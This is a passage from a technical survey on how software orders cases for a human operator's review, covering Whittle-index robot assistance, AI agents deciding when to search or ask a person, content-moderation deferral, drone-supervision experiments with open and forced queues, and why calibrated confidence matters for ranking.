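In the five-case example, sorting by the value of a perfect answer put B first and lost the answers to C and A. Lawler and Moore's method for choosing cases by deadline avoids this if it uses those values as rewards instead of the threat scores. It picks C, A, D and B, in that order, and all four answers arrive in time. They are worth 69 in total, compared with 54 for the simple ranking.

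B is the most valuable case, but it takes 60 seconds to review and can wait. Taking it first loses answers worth 15, but only because C and A are also in the queue. A score calculated from B alone would be the same whether or not they were there.

Cases can also change while they wait. A drone may fly closer and get a picture that its software can classify, so the case no longer needs a person. Handling that case first would have delayed the others to get an answer the drone was about to find by itself.

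Finding the best schedule for the whole queue often takes too long when machines can make progress alone. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that can do every task alone, or faster with an operator's help. It proves that finding the schedule that completes all the missions soonest is NP-hard, even if the length of every task is known. A standard solver took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, but about five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Researchers have therefore looked for faster rules that come close to the best schedule.

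### Putting a price on the operator's time

One such rule charges a notional price for the operator's time whenever a robot gets help. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies it to simulated delivery robots in a city. Each robot drives through a series of waypoints and may get stuck, in which case it stays there until an operator helps. An operator can also help a robot that is still moving.

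The software evaluates each robot separately, as if help were always available at a fixed penalty per unit of the operator's time. Helping is worthwhile only if the penalty is low enough. The Whittle index, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, is the penalty at which helping and not helping are equally good. The operator goes to the robot with the highest index, as long as that index is above zero.

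In this invented example, each robot's chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long it has been trying:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay per minute | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to finish alone | 4 min | 3 min |
| Average time to finish with help | 2 min | 2 min |
| Delay cost that help saves | 4 | 3 |
| Saving per minute of the operator's time (Whittle index) | 2 | 1.5 |

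The cμ rule, which divides the cost rate by the time the operator needs, would put robot 2 first. The index puts robot 1 first because robot 2 gains less from help. If the operator moves to the other robot as soon as either one finishes, the expected total cost is 11.2 when starting with robot 1 and 11.3 when starting with robot 2, so the index gives the slightly better order. For cases that only the operator can settle, the index gives the same order as the cμ rule.

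The index exists only if raising the charge for the operator's time never makes help worthwhile where it wasn't before. This condition, called indexability, can fail when help prevents trouble. Suppose the operator can escort a robot past a hazard in one minute, but needs 20 minutes to free a robot that gets stuck there. At a low charge, it may be best to let the robot try alone and free it if necessary. At a higher charge, the possible 20-minute repair adds enough to the total that the escort becomes worthwhile. At a still higher charge, no help is worthwhile. The robot therefore has no single charge below which it should have an escort and above which it should not.

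Dahiya and colleagues proved that the condition always holds if the operator can drive a stuck robot on to its next waypoint as easily as a moving one. If the operator must first return the robot to normal, the condition holds as long as faults are not too common and repairs succeed often enough. In random tests without these limits, between 940 and 999 of 1,000 robot models met the condition, depending on how heavily the model discounted future costs.

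In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy's cost stayed within 13% of the optimum. With larger fleets, its cost was lower than that of helping stuck robots at random, looking one or two steps ahead, or choosing the robot that would benefit most, ignoring the demand on the operator's time. For nine robots and three operators, the index policy took about two millionths of a second per decision using indices calculated in advance, compared with about a minute for looking two steps ahead.

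The simulations assume that the software has each robot's true chances of success and that the operator can switch robots at every step without losing time. They also assume that what happens to one robot does not affect another, which would be false for several drones watching the same convoy.

### Agents that can search, work or ask

The Whittle index still scores each robot from its own state. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* examines whether any such score can always give the right order. It models software agents that share one person. Each agent's task is missing some information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase.

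In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information or work on parts of the task that do not need it. It can also send a question to the person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The agent can keep searching or working while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A drone, for example, could search by circling for a better picture or work by continuing its patrol.

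An agent with no other work left should keep searching while it waits if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each answer and 1 for each period of waiting, and the person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search then avoids a total penalty of 3. If a search carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3.3%.

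Suppose also that the information is in the records with probability 0.6 and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the information is missing, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search, 4% for the fifth and 2% for the sixth. The agent should stop after five failures.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. In one example, an agent with no work left should search first and ask only if the search fails, so there is a 50% chance that the person has to answer. If the agent still has one unit of work, it should ask at once, because the person can answer while it works. That chance then rises to 75%.

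Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because asking early no longer means giving up the search. In the same example, the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions agents send is therefore a poor measure of how well they use a person's time.

### Why no score for a single case is always right

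Three tasks are enough to prove that such scores can fail. In this example, the person is always available and answers one question per period. Each search carries a penalty of 0.01, and each answered question carries a total penalty of 0.10. The agents have no other work left, and a second search never helps.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
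| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose first that only A and B are waiting. Whichever question the person answers, it is best for the other agent to search in the meantime. The first period then costs 4 + 1 for delay and 0.11 for the answer and the search. If the search fails, the person answers the remaining question in the second period, which costs another 4.1 for A or 1.1 for B. The expected totals are

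A first: 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10

B first: 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 ≈ 6.14.

The person should therefore answer A first. If C is also waiting, the first period costs 5.61. C alone would then cost another 0.6, B and C together 2.2, and A and C together 5.2. The totals become

A first: 5.61 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 7.65

B first: 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36.

Now the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. If the person starts with A, B's search will probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting. If the person starts with B, A's search will probably succeed, leaving only C. A score based on each task alone cannot rank A above B in the first queue and below B in the second.

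But such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets. It changed which question the person should answer first in only 0.8%, because in the other reversals the third task came first. Scoring each case separately can therefore work well most of the time, at least in queues like these, where the harm from delay grows at a steady rate and no case expires.

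### Pricing pairs of cases

To allow for these interactions without planning the whole queue, the paper proposes a Pairwise Coordination Policy. For every two tasks, the software calculates

price of the pair = lowest cost if they share one person − lowest cost if each has its own.

Suppose two tasks lose 4 and 1 units of value per period of delay, neither agent can make progress without the person, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so having both in the queue adds an expected loss of 2 units.

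The software estimates the future cost of the whole queue by adding the cost of each task alone and the extra cost each pair adds. In each period, it chooses the actions that minimise the immediate cost plus this estimate. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. In the example with A, B and C, at most two tasks are left after the first answer, so the policy chooses correctly.

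If no search can succeed and the person has to answer every question, the policy is always within a factor of two of the optimum. In 180 simulated queues of this kind, it was always within 6% of the optimum. No such general guarantee exists when searches can succeed.

The main test used 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum:

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case | Average saving from switching to the pairwise policy |
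|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the pair prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

Most of the saving over the three standard rules comes from deciding well, for each task, when to search and when to ask. The pair prices add little on average in these small queues, but they prevent some large losses. They save more as the number of tasks grows, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48 in a separate simulation.

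The savings arise because agents that ignore the pair prices search too little. In a case study, agents running on the language model gpt-6.1-sol had to choose suppliers for four purchases. In the hardest setting, the person was available a quarter of the time, and each search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. A successful search saved the agent 4.5 in waiting and answer costs, so a search saved that agent only about 1.1 on average, less than it cost.

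But a successful search also shortens the queue. If the other three agents could get their answers only from the person and had no other work, a successful search would save each of them another 4 on average, bringing the total saving to 16.5 and making a search worth about 4. In this setting, the pairwise policy's cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of the version without pair prices. When the person was always available, the pair prices made little or no difference.

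The agents made no mistakes in these tests, and a script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. In a separate simulation, the pairwise policy's average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum when the software's estimate of one of the probabilities was wrong. But when the software underestimated how often the person was available, the worst case was 10% above the optimum, and the version without pair prices did better on average.

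None of this shows how a drone crew would perform. In the model, every answer takes one period and an agent never acts on a guess. A system that supervises drones must act on a guess whenever a deadline passes and it takes the default action.

### Robots that decline to queue

Another way to protect the operator's time is to keep some cases out of the queue. Queueing theorists say that a customer balks if it sees the line and decides not to join. In P. Naor's 1969 model, a customer joins if

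value of service ≥ number already in the system × mean service time × cost of waiting per unit of time.

If an answer is worth 10 and loses 0.05 for each second the case waits, and reviews take 40 seconds on average, each case ahead in the queue reduces the value of a new case's answer by 2. The new case should join the queue if at most five cases are ahead of it. This rule counts only the new case's own wait and ignores the delay to later cases, so following it can make the queue too long for the cases as a whole. Naor's paper was about regulating queues with tolls.

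Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, used reinforcement learning to train robots to balk (decline to join the operator's queue) in a way that helped the whole team. In their simulation, five boats monitored water quality under one operator. A boat could ask for help when its battery ran low, it had to cross a dangerous area or it might lose its connection. If it carried on without help, it failed with probability 0.9, 0.4 or 0.2 respectively, and a failure took the operator longer to fix.

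The trained boats spent up to 68% less time idle than boats that always joined a first-in-first-out queue. The problems arrived fast enough to fill 93% of the operator's time, so turning away even a few requests would have shortened the queue considerably. Boats that could see the queue's length waited 40% less on average than trained boats that could not.

Raeissi and Farinelli accept the extra failures because in their setting a failure only wastes time. For a flagged case, balking means accepting the default action, so the software would have to include the expected loss from that action when deciding whether to balk.

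### Admitting a case only when it is worth the congestion

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a rule that weighs this loss against the delay to other cases. When a post arrives on a social platform, software immediately keeps or removes it and decides whether to send it to human reviewers, who can reverse the decision. Each type of post has a lifetime, the period during which people would view it.

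The software first calculates the loss that a correct review could avoid:

avoidable loss = smaller of the expected losses from keeping and removing the post, per period × lifetime.

The first part is the value of a perfect answer from the previous section, here counted per period. The software admits the post to the queue if

β × avoidable loss ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting,

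where β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With four types and a longest lifetime of 100 periods, β is 0.05. A post with an avoidable loss of 60 gets in if at most three of its type are waiting. One with an avoidable loss of 10 gets in only if there are none.

The longer the queue, the more a post must need human review before the software adds it. This requirement rises when reviewers are busy and falls to zero when they have nothing to do, so the software does not need to forecast how many posts will arrive. A fixed threshold admits more posts than people can review during a surge, and in quiet periods it leaves reviewers idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

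Lykouris and Weng show the problems with sending no posts to human review and with sending all of them. Suppose one post arrives in each period and a review takes two periods on average, so reviewers can handle at most half the posts. If the software sends none, the platform suffers the avoidable loss on every post. If it sends all of them, the queue grows until reviewers reach each post only after its lifetime is over.

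In both cases, the extra loss compared with the best possible use of the reviewers grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under the new rule, the guaranteed limit on this loss grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime, so it would rise about tenfold if posts stayed up 100 times as long.

A second rule decides what people review next. The software picks the type with the largest

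service rate × number waiting,

and the reviewer takes the oldest post of that type. If reviewers can check three texts a minute or one video, four waiting texts score 12 and ten waiting videos score 10, so a text goes next. The avoidable loss does not appear in this formula, but it still has an effect. Types with a higher avoidable loss can build up longer queues before the software stops admitting them, and longer queues get more attention.

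Like Smith's rule, this order suits harm that builds up steadily, but it ignores sudden deadlines. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. The basic version assumes that the typical harm of each type of post is known in advance, but the software can learn this only from posts that people have reviewed.

### Why borderline cases are not always the best to refer

Platforms commonly remove posts that look clearly harmful, keep those that look clearly harmless and send the rest to reviewers. This makes good use of reviewers if harm varies around its average by the same amount for every type of post. Lykouris and Weng point out that the amount often differs between types.

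Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. The average harm is zero, so the type is exactly borderline. The software's expected loss is 0.5 whether it keeps or removes such a post.

In a second type, 90% of posts do 5 units of good and 10% do 20 units of harm. The average is 2.5 units of good, so the software keeps these posts and would not treat them as borderline. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from keeping one and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from removing it. Reviewing one therefore still avoids an expected loss of 2, four times as much as reviewing a borderline post.

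How long people will view a post also matters, so a borderline post that will be seen for an hour may be less worth reviewing than a fairly clear one that will stay up for a week.

Leaving some cases out of the queue can also make the rest easier to order. In the five-case example, if the operator is right 90% of the time and the system is allowed to overrule the operator's answer, reviewing A or E has no value. If the software leaves both out, the operator can take C, D and B in deadline order and finish them at 20, 60 and 120 seconds, all before their deadlines. But if the system needs a person's approval to treat an object as hostile, A has to stay in the queue.

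## What operators do when a machine sets the order

An ordering rule helps only if the operator takes the case the software puts first and answers it as well as any other. A forced queue presents one case at a time in an order the machine sets. An open queue shows all the waiting cases and lets the operator choose. Choosing takes time, and the operator may choose badly, but an open queue also lets them fit the cases around their other work.

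### Open and forced queues in robot teams

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues compared the two kinds of queue in two experiments with simulated rescue robots. They wanted to test what they call the attention scheduling hypothesis, that a machine can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without making the person less efficient.

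The robots drove themselves through an office building while the operator watched their camera pictures for victims and marked each victim on a map. Sometimes a robot failed, and the operator had to steer it by hand to its next waypoint. Finding victims was the main task, and recovering failed robots was secondary. None of the participants had controlled robots before.

In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had an open queue of failed robots, one had a forced first-in-first-out queue, and one had no alarms. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered and the two queues should have given the same results.

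Lewis and colleagues measured the time between each failure and the moment the operator selected the failed robot. The total per session was 933 seconds with the open queue, 1,120 with the forced queue and 1,210 without alarms. Six robots ran for 15 minutes each, a combined 5,400 seconds, so they spent about 17%, 21% and 22% of their running time waiting for the operator to select them. On this measure, only the difference between the open queue and no alarms was statistically significant.

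The clearest evidence against the forced queue came from the main task, where operators took a total of 1,548 seconds to select robots that had a victim in view, compared with 1,303 seconds with the open queue. The difference was significant, although operators found about as many victims with either queue.

In the second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure. In an earlier trial with ten people, a robot whose position had stopped updating on the map took the longest to fix, and a stuck robot or a frozen camera took the least time. These repair times made it possible to add a forced queue that always presented the quickest repair next (shortest-job-first). The hypothesis was that this queue would give the best results.

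| Average per session | Open queue | Forced, shortest-job-first | Forced, first-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

The open queue did significantly better than first-in-first-out on every measure except missed victims. Shortest-job-first resolved nearly as many failures as the open queue, but this is a weak result because counting completed repairs favours a rule that does the quick ones first.

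A miss was a victim who appeared in a robot's camera picture but whom the operator did not mark. More victims came into view with the open queue, since operators missed more but found about as many as with the other two queues. Robots also travelled slightly further in the open-queue sessions, though not significantly so. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring the queue and choosing robots left operators less attention for the pictures.

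### Why the forced queues gained so little

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the experiments do not confirm the hypothesis, and they offer two explanations. One is that people switch tasks less efficiently when they have not chosen the next task themselves. An operator who receives a single alarm must find that robot on the map, possibly far from where they were just looking, and work out what is around it. The alarm also gives them no information about the other robots.

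The other explanation is that the machine's order may conflict with the operator's own plan. An operator about to mark a victim in one robot's picture may ignore another robot's alarm, or may want to fix the robot they are already looking at. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often operators put off the robot the machine presented, a figure that would help separate the two explanations.

The time it takes to switch between cases can make a good schedule miss a deadline. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2022 review, reports that a person may need up to seven seconds to regain awareness of a task after switching to it. Suppose the operator in the five-case example needs seven seconds to reorient between reviews. The plan that took C, A, D and B in that order now finishes C at 20 seconds, A at 57 and D at 104, four seconds after D's deadline. Software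 could allow for this by adding the switching time to each review. But an operator who can see the whole queue may be able to save some of that time by choosing a case that resembles the last one.

Evidence is mixed on whether forced queues weaken an operator's grasp of the situation. Lewis and colleagues treat quick marking of victims as a sign that the operator knew where the robots were. People marked victims fastest with the open queue in the second experiment, but slowest with it in the first, where they took 17.6 seconds per victim, compared with 16 with the forced queue and 14.9 without alarms.

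Operators rated their overall workload similarly for all the displays. In the second experiment, they resolved the most failures with the open queue but also reported the most frustration with it.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, interpret the second experiment more favourably. They note that shortest-job-first did not differ significantly from the best queue on any measure except missed victims, where it came in the middle. The other two queues each came last on at least one measure. They conclude that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively.

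Operators did better with a sensible forced order than with a poor one. Compared with free choice, the sensible order caused little measurable harm but brought no clear benefit. In a study of 30 people, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that two displays are equally good. Operators took 23% longer to mark victims with shortest-job-first than with the open queue, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

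The failures were also easier to order than flagged cases would be, because they had no deadlines and no robot mattered more than another. Most people can pick out a quick repair from a list, but few could work out in their heads which four of five cases to answer before their deadlines. Lewis and colleagues expect that forced queues might do better than free choice when choosing is harder.

### Advice about future bottlenecks

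Software can also advise an operator about the schedule without forcing an order. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested this in the 12-person, four-drone experiment described at the start. The drones had to strike each target within a set period. Three people used each of these kinds of help:

| Display | What the software did |
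|---|---|
| Text table | Listed the schedule and the next expected action |
| Timeline | Showed the same schedule as coloured bars |
| Timeline with bottleneck warnings | Also highlighted busy periods and recommended which strikes to postpone |
| Timeline with automatic firing | Also armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it |

A bottleneck was a period when two or more drones would need the operator at once. Operators could ask a simulated higher authority to postpone a strike. It almost always agreed if they asked 15 minutes ahead, but never if they asked at the last moment.

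Everyone completed a session with seven unexpected events, such as new targets or threats, and another with 13. With seven events, performance was similar on all the displays. With 13, the people with bottleneck warnings did worst, even though the warnings were meant to help them handle this kind of load. Other researchers had earlier tested systems that propose an action and wait for the operator's consent. One experiment found that these systems improved performance, while a later one found no difference.

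People who received warnings asked for too many postponements. In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010), they made more than twice as many requests on average as people without automated support. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee) suggests that participants kept trying to remove every future conflict because they had no rule for when to stop. They neglected drones that needed them at that moment.

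The design of the warnings probably made this worse. The software's predictions were fairly reliable for the next five minutes and much less reliable 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display highlighted both the same way. The software also assessed each conflict separately, so following its advice could remove one bottleneck and create another, or make a drone late for its next target.

Better advice about order could have shortened only the time that drones waited while the operator was busy with another. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found that this was a small share of all the waiting:

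| Cause of waiting | Session with 7 events | Session with 13 events |
|---|---|---|
| Operator had not noticed that the drone needed attention | 63% | 72% |
| Operator was planning or entering commands for that drone | 32% | 17% |
| Operator was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% |

The share more than doubled in the busier session, so order matters more as load rises. Participants whose drones waited unnoticed for longer also had much lower scores.

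### Overload and wrong targets

In the busier session, some participants could no longer keep up. Some of them concentrated on a few drones and temporarily ignored the rest, while the others tried to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines.

Cummings and Mitchell illustrate the difference with two participants. One looked after two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to handle all four and missed six. This operator left one drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped carrying out its mission, and sent two drones home only after the mission had gone badly wrong.

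Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators do better if they ignore some vehicles for short periods. This agrees with the earlier mathematical result that it can be best to drop some cases and spend enough time on the others. However, participants chose their own strategies, which weakens the experiment's support for this conclusion. The more capable participants may have been quicker to see that they could not manage all four drones.

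Overload also led to attacks on the wrong targets. During each session, the operator received a message, with an audible alert, cancelling the attack on certain targets. Across all 12 participants, drones destroyed seven of these cancelled targets in the sessions with 13 events and one in the sessions with seven events. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%. The difference in the number of errors was statistically significant.

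Cummings and Mitchell also see signs of automation bias, the failure to look for evidence that the computer is wrong. Participants whose software fired automatically had up to 30 seconds to veto each action, and they seemed to understand the situation better than the other participants. Yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than people with the plain timeline or the bottleneck warnings. They may have let the software fire without checking each target against the latest orders.

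But people with the text table, who had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, also destroyed more cancelled targets than those two groups. An overloaded person can overlook a cancellation whether or not software does the firing. Mitchell and colleagues found no significant difference in these errors between the kinds of help, so the experiment does not show that automatic firing caused them.

Three people per display are too few to settle such questions. Even if two displays are equally good, there is a 10% chance that everyone using one will outscore everyone using the other, because this happens in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six people between two displays. With four displays, there are six pairs in which this could happen. An ordinary statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of three only if their true averages were about three standard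 deviations apart. The comparison between quiet and busy sessions is more reliable because all 12 people experienced both.

### Showing the effect of a postponement

Cummings and colleagues redesigned the bottleneck display so that operators could see what a postponement would do before they requested it. Each drone had a small grey rectangle beside its timeline. Triangles grew from the rectangle's left side to show targets the drone would reach too late, and from its right side to show conflicts with other drones. If the operator ticked a target, yellow triangles showed the problems postponing it could create.

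They tested two versions. The local version showed how a postponement would affect the drone involved, and the wider version showed how it would affect all four drones. Fifteen students and young professionals took part. Five used each version, and five had only a timeline. As before, each participant completed a quiet session and a busy one.

People with the local version scored significantly higher than both other groups, and people with the wider version did no better than those with only a timeline. One might have expected the wider version to do better, since delaying one strike can cause trouble for another drone. In the busy session, operators with the local version also maintained their awareness of the situation, while awareness fell in the other two groups.

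With the wider version, ticking one target could change the figures for all four drones, and operators had to combine the changes to judge whether the postponement was worthwhile. They ticked and unticked the same target an average of 18.2 times, compared with 8.7 for the local version, apparently to work out what had changed.

This result matters for the rules in the previous section, which perform better because they account for each case's effect on the rest of the queue. Software can calculate this effect in a fraction of a second, but an operator under pressure may not be able to use a display that shows every part of the calculation. Cummings and colleagues suggest that software calculate the severity of each conflict and alert the operator only when the severity passes a threshold.

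The most successful participants concentrated on late arrivals. A late arrival meant that the drone would certainly miss its target unless someone acted, whereas a conflict meant only that the operator might be busy. This suggested leaving conflicts out, so *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings, 2007) compared the local display with a simpler bar chart that showed only late arrivals. The local display gave the best performance and the lowest perceived workload. Warnings about future conflicts therefore seem to be useful when the display also shows the downsides of avoiding them.

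These findings are tentative because each group had only five people. The scores in the 2010 paper also included a penalty for excessive requests, which could favour a display that discouraged them. But when Cummings and Brzezinski adjusted for the number of requests, the local version still scored higher than both alternatives.

### What people choose when they are free to choose

An open queue relies on the operator to choose well. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) combines the results of 31 experiments into a model of how people choose between tasks they cannot do at the same time. In the model, the person repeatedly decides whether to stay with the current task or switch to another. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient (something draws attention to it).

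People stayed with their current task about 60% of the time. In many of the experiments, the instructions were to divide turns equally between two tasks in random order, so people with no preference would have stayed half the time. When one task was easier, they chose it 63% of the time.

In one set of experiments with four tasks, people favoured a salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. In a study of interruptions in a real workplace, a visible reminder gave a task a 28% advantage over a task without one.

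Operators' preference for easy tasks may help explain why shortest-job-first did not beat the open queue in the robot experiment. If easy repairs were also quick, operators choosing for themselves would have come close to shortest-job-first anyway. Lewis and colleagues had recognised that their forced queue could do better only if unaided operators were not already following the same rule.

The same preference could do harm with flagged cases. The cases where an operator's answer is most valuable are often ones the software could not settle, and some of those will be difficult for a person too. An operator with an open queue might put them off while answering clear cases whose outcome would have been the same without an answer. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, add that people are less likely to leave a difficult task once they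 have started it. A difficult picture could therefore wait a long time and then delay every case behind it.

These predictions go somewhat beyond the evidence. Most of the experiments measured choices that took about a second or less, and many did not overload the participants. Wickens and colleagues had enough data to estimate the strength of only two tendencies, staying with the current task and preferring easier ones.

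People may also make the opposite mistake of giving importance too much weight. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found that people who did not plan ahead tended to do this and performed worse as a result. When tasks differed in length, people focused on importance and neglected urgency and task length. Ordering the five example cases by threat alone had the same weakness.

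Operators also differ in where they look. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records people's gaze while they supervise several robots and then prompts them to explain what drew their attention. Gaze patterns varied between participants, so a display that guides one operator well may work less well for another.

No direct replication of the robot-queue experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though related studies have. *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (2026) examines how importance and difficulty together affect switching between supervisory tasks on several displays. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, study how workload and priority affect people's reliance on an AI aid that explains itself. Neither study was designed to compare open and forced queues.

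### Dimming cases instead of hiding them

A display can show the machine's priorities and still leave the choice to the operator. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested such a display with 27 experienced US Navy users in a simulated air-defence task. The participants watched a crowded airspace and responded to significant threats. Software continuously assessed the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

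Dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25% more timely, with an especially large improvement for threats towards the edges of the display. It barely changed which aircraft the participants judged to be threatening, and 25 of the 27 participants preferred the display with dimming.

The participants spot-checked the software's assessments, which they could do because dimmed aircraft remained on the screen. A forced queue prevents this check because the operator cannot see the cases that the software has ranked lower. But the experiment compared dimming with an ordinary display, not a forced queue, so it does not show whether dimming or a forced queue would produce faster or better decisions. The participants were also experts, and novices might have checked less often or less well.

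The method of reducing clutter may not matter much. *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* tested dimming symbols, replacing them with dots, shrinking them and removing them. Fifteen Air Force pilots searched faster and more accurately with each method than with a cluttered display. However, removing symbols would also prevent operators from checking what the software had ranked low.

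Software could dim the flagged cases where an operator's answer is worth least, instead of the least threatening ones. In the five-case example, it would dim A and E if the system were allowed to overrule the operator who is right 90% of the time. The most threatening case would then be one of the faintest on the screen. The naval experiment did not test such a display, and operators might well insist on checking that case anyway.

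Some current tools sort cases into broad levels and leave the rest to the operator. *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*, published in October 2026, describes software that helps airline staff prepare for incoming flights. The software sorts their actions into four priority levels, but when several flights are critical at once, it shows them side by side and lets the operator choose. Of 1,000 deliberately difficult simulated cases, 370 reached the critical level. Existing evidence does not settle how many alerts an operator can handle or how to choose between simultaneous critical cases, according to the paper.

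## When the machine's priority estimates are wrong

All the ordering rules depend on the software's probabilities, which may be wrong. In the five-case example, half of all objects that look like the one in case B are hostile, so the correct probability is 0.50. The table shows how B's position changes if the software reports a different figure and the other four cases stay the same.

| Reported probability for B | Threat score | Rank by threat | Value of a perfect answer | Rank by value |
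|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 30 | 2nd | 30 | 1st |
| 0.99 | 59.4 | 2nd | 0.6 | Last |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | Last | 0.6 | Last |

If the software estimates a 0.99 probability that B is hostile, it treats B as hostile and is wrong half the time. An operator's answer would still avoid an expected loss of 30, but the software calculates that loss as 0.6. Ranking by threat would at least keep B near the top. If the estimate is 0.01, ranking by either threat or expected loss avoided puts B at the bottom.

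Reviewing the case may not correct the error. Suppose an operator who is right 90% of the time says the object is harmless. If the machine had put the probability that the object is hostile at 0.50, that answer lowers it to 0.10. If the machine had put it at 0.99, the same answer lowers it only to 0.92, so a system that is allowed to overrule the operator would still treat the object as hostile.

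A wrong estimate does the most harm in a crowded queue. With only five cases, the operator following the best schedule still answers C, A, D and B in time, even if the software undervalues B. If a sixth case arrives that takes 40 seconds, expires after 130 and has a value of 1, the operator has time after C, A and D for either B or the new case, but not both. The software picks the new case because it estimates B's value at 0.6, when B is actually worth 30.

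### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model labels correctly. If the model reports a probability of 0.99 for case B instead of 0.51, the label is "hostile" either way, so the model's accuracy does not change. But the value of a perfect answer falls from 29.4 to 0.6. A ranking by value therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right.

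Suppose an operator who never makes mistakes can review 30 of 100 cases. One model labels 90 of them correctly but reports 99% confidence in every label. Because the scores are identical, the operator has to choose cases at random, and finds about three of the ten errors, leaving seven. A second model labels only about 84 correctly, but it reports 95% confidence in 70 cases and 60% in the other 30, and its accuracy in each group matches those figures. The operator reviews the 30 doubtful cases and corrects about 12 errors, which leaves three or four, so the less accurate model gives the better final result.

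A model's confidence scores must be calibrated and must also separate doubtful cases from clear ones. If the first model had reported 90% confidence in every label, it would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can depend heavily on the material. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. For one small model, this score was close to calibrated on a set of mathematics problems. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the same model was right only 68% of the time, and a larger model 79%. Below full agreement, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy on the medical questions.

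Unfamiliar inputs are a problem because developers measure calibration on past cases. A figure of 0.99 that held for last year's vehicles may not hold for a new type of vehicle. Lee and colleagues give an example from content moderation, where models cannot reliably recognise hate speech that refers to a recent terrorist attack.

Calibration can also fail when the objects look the same as before but more of them are hostile. Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022), in *Scheduling with Predictions*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how many urgent scans are hidden among those that software labels non-urgent. For drones, suppose the software gives a low rank to 10% of hostile objects and 90% of harmless ones. If h is the share of all objects that are hostile, the hostile share of the low-ranked cases is

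0.1 × h ÷ (0.1 × h + 0.9 × (1 − h)).

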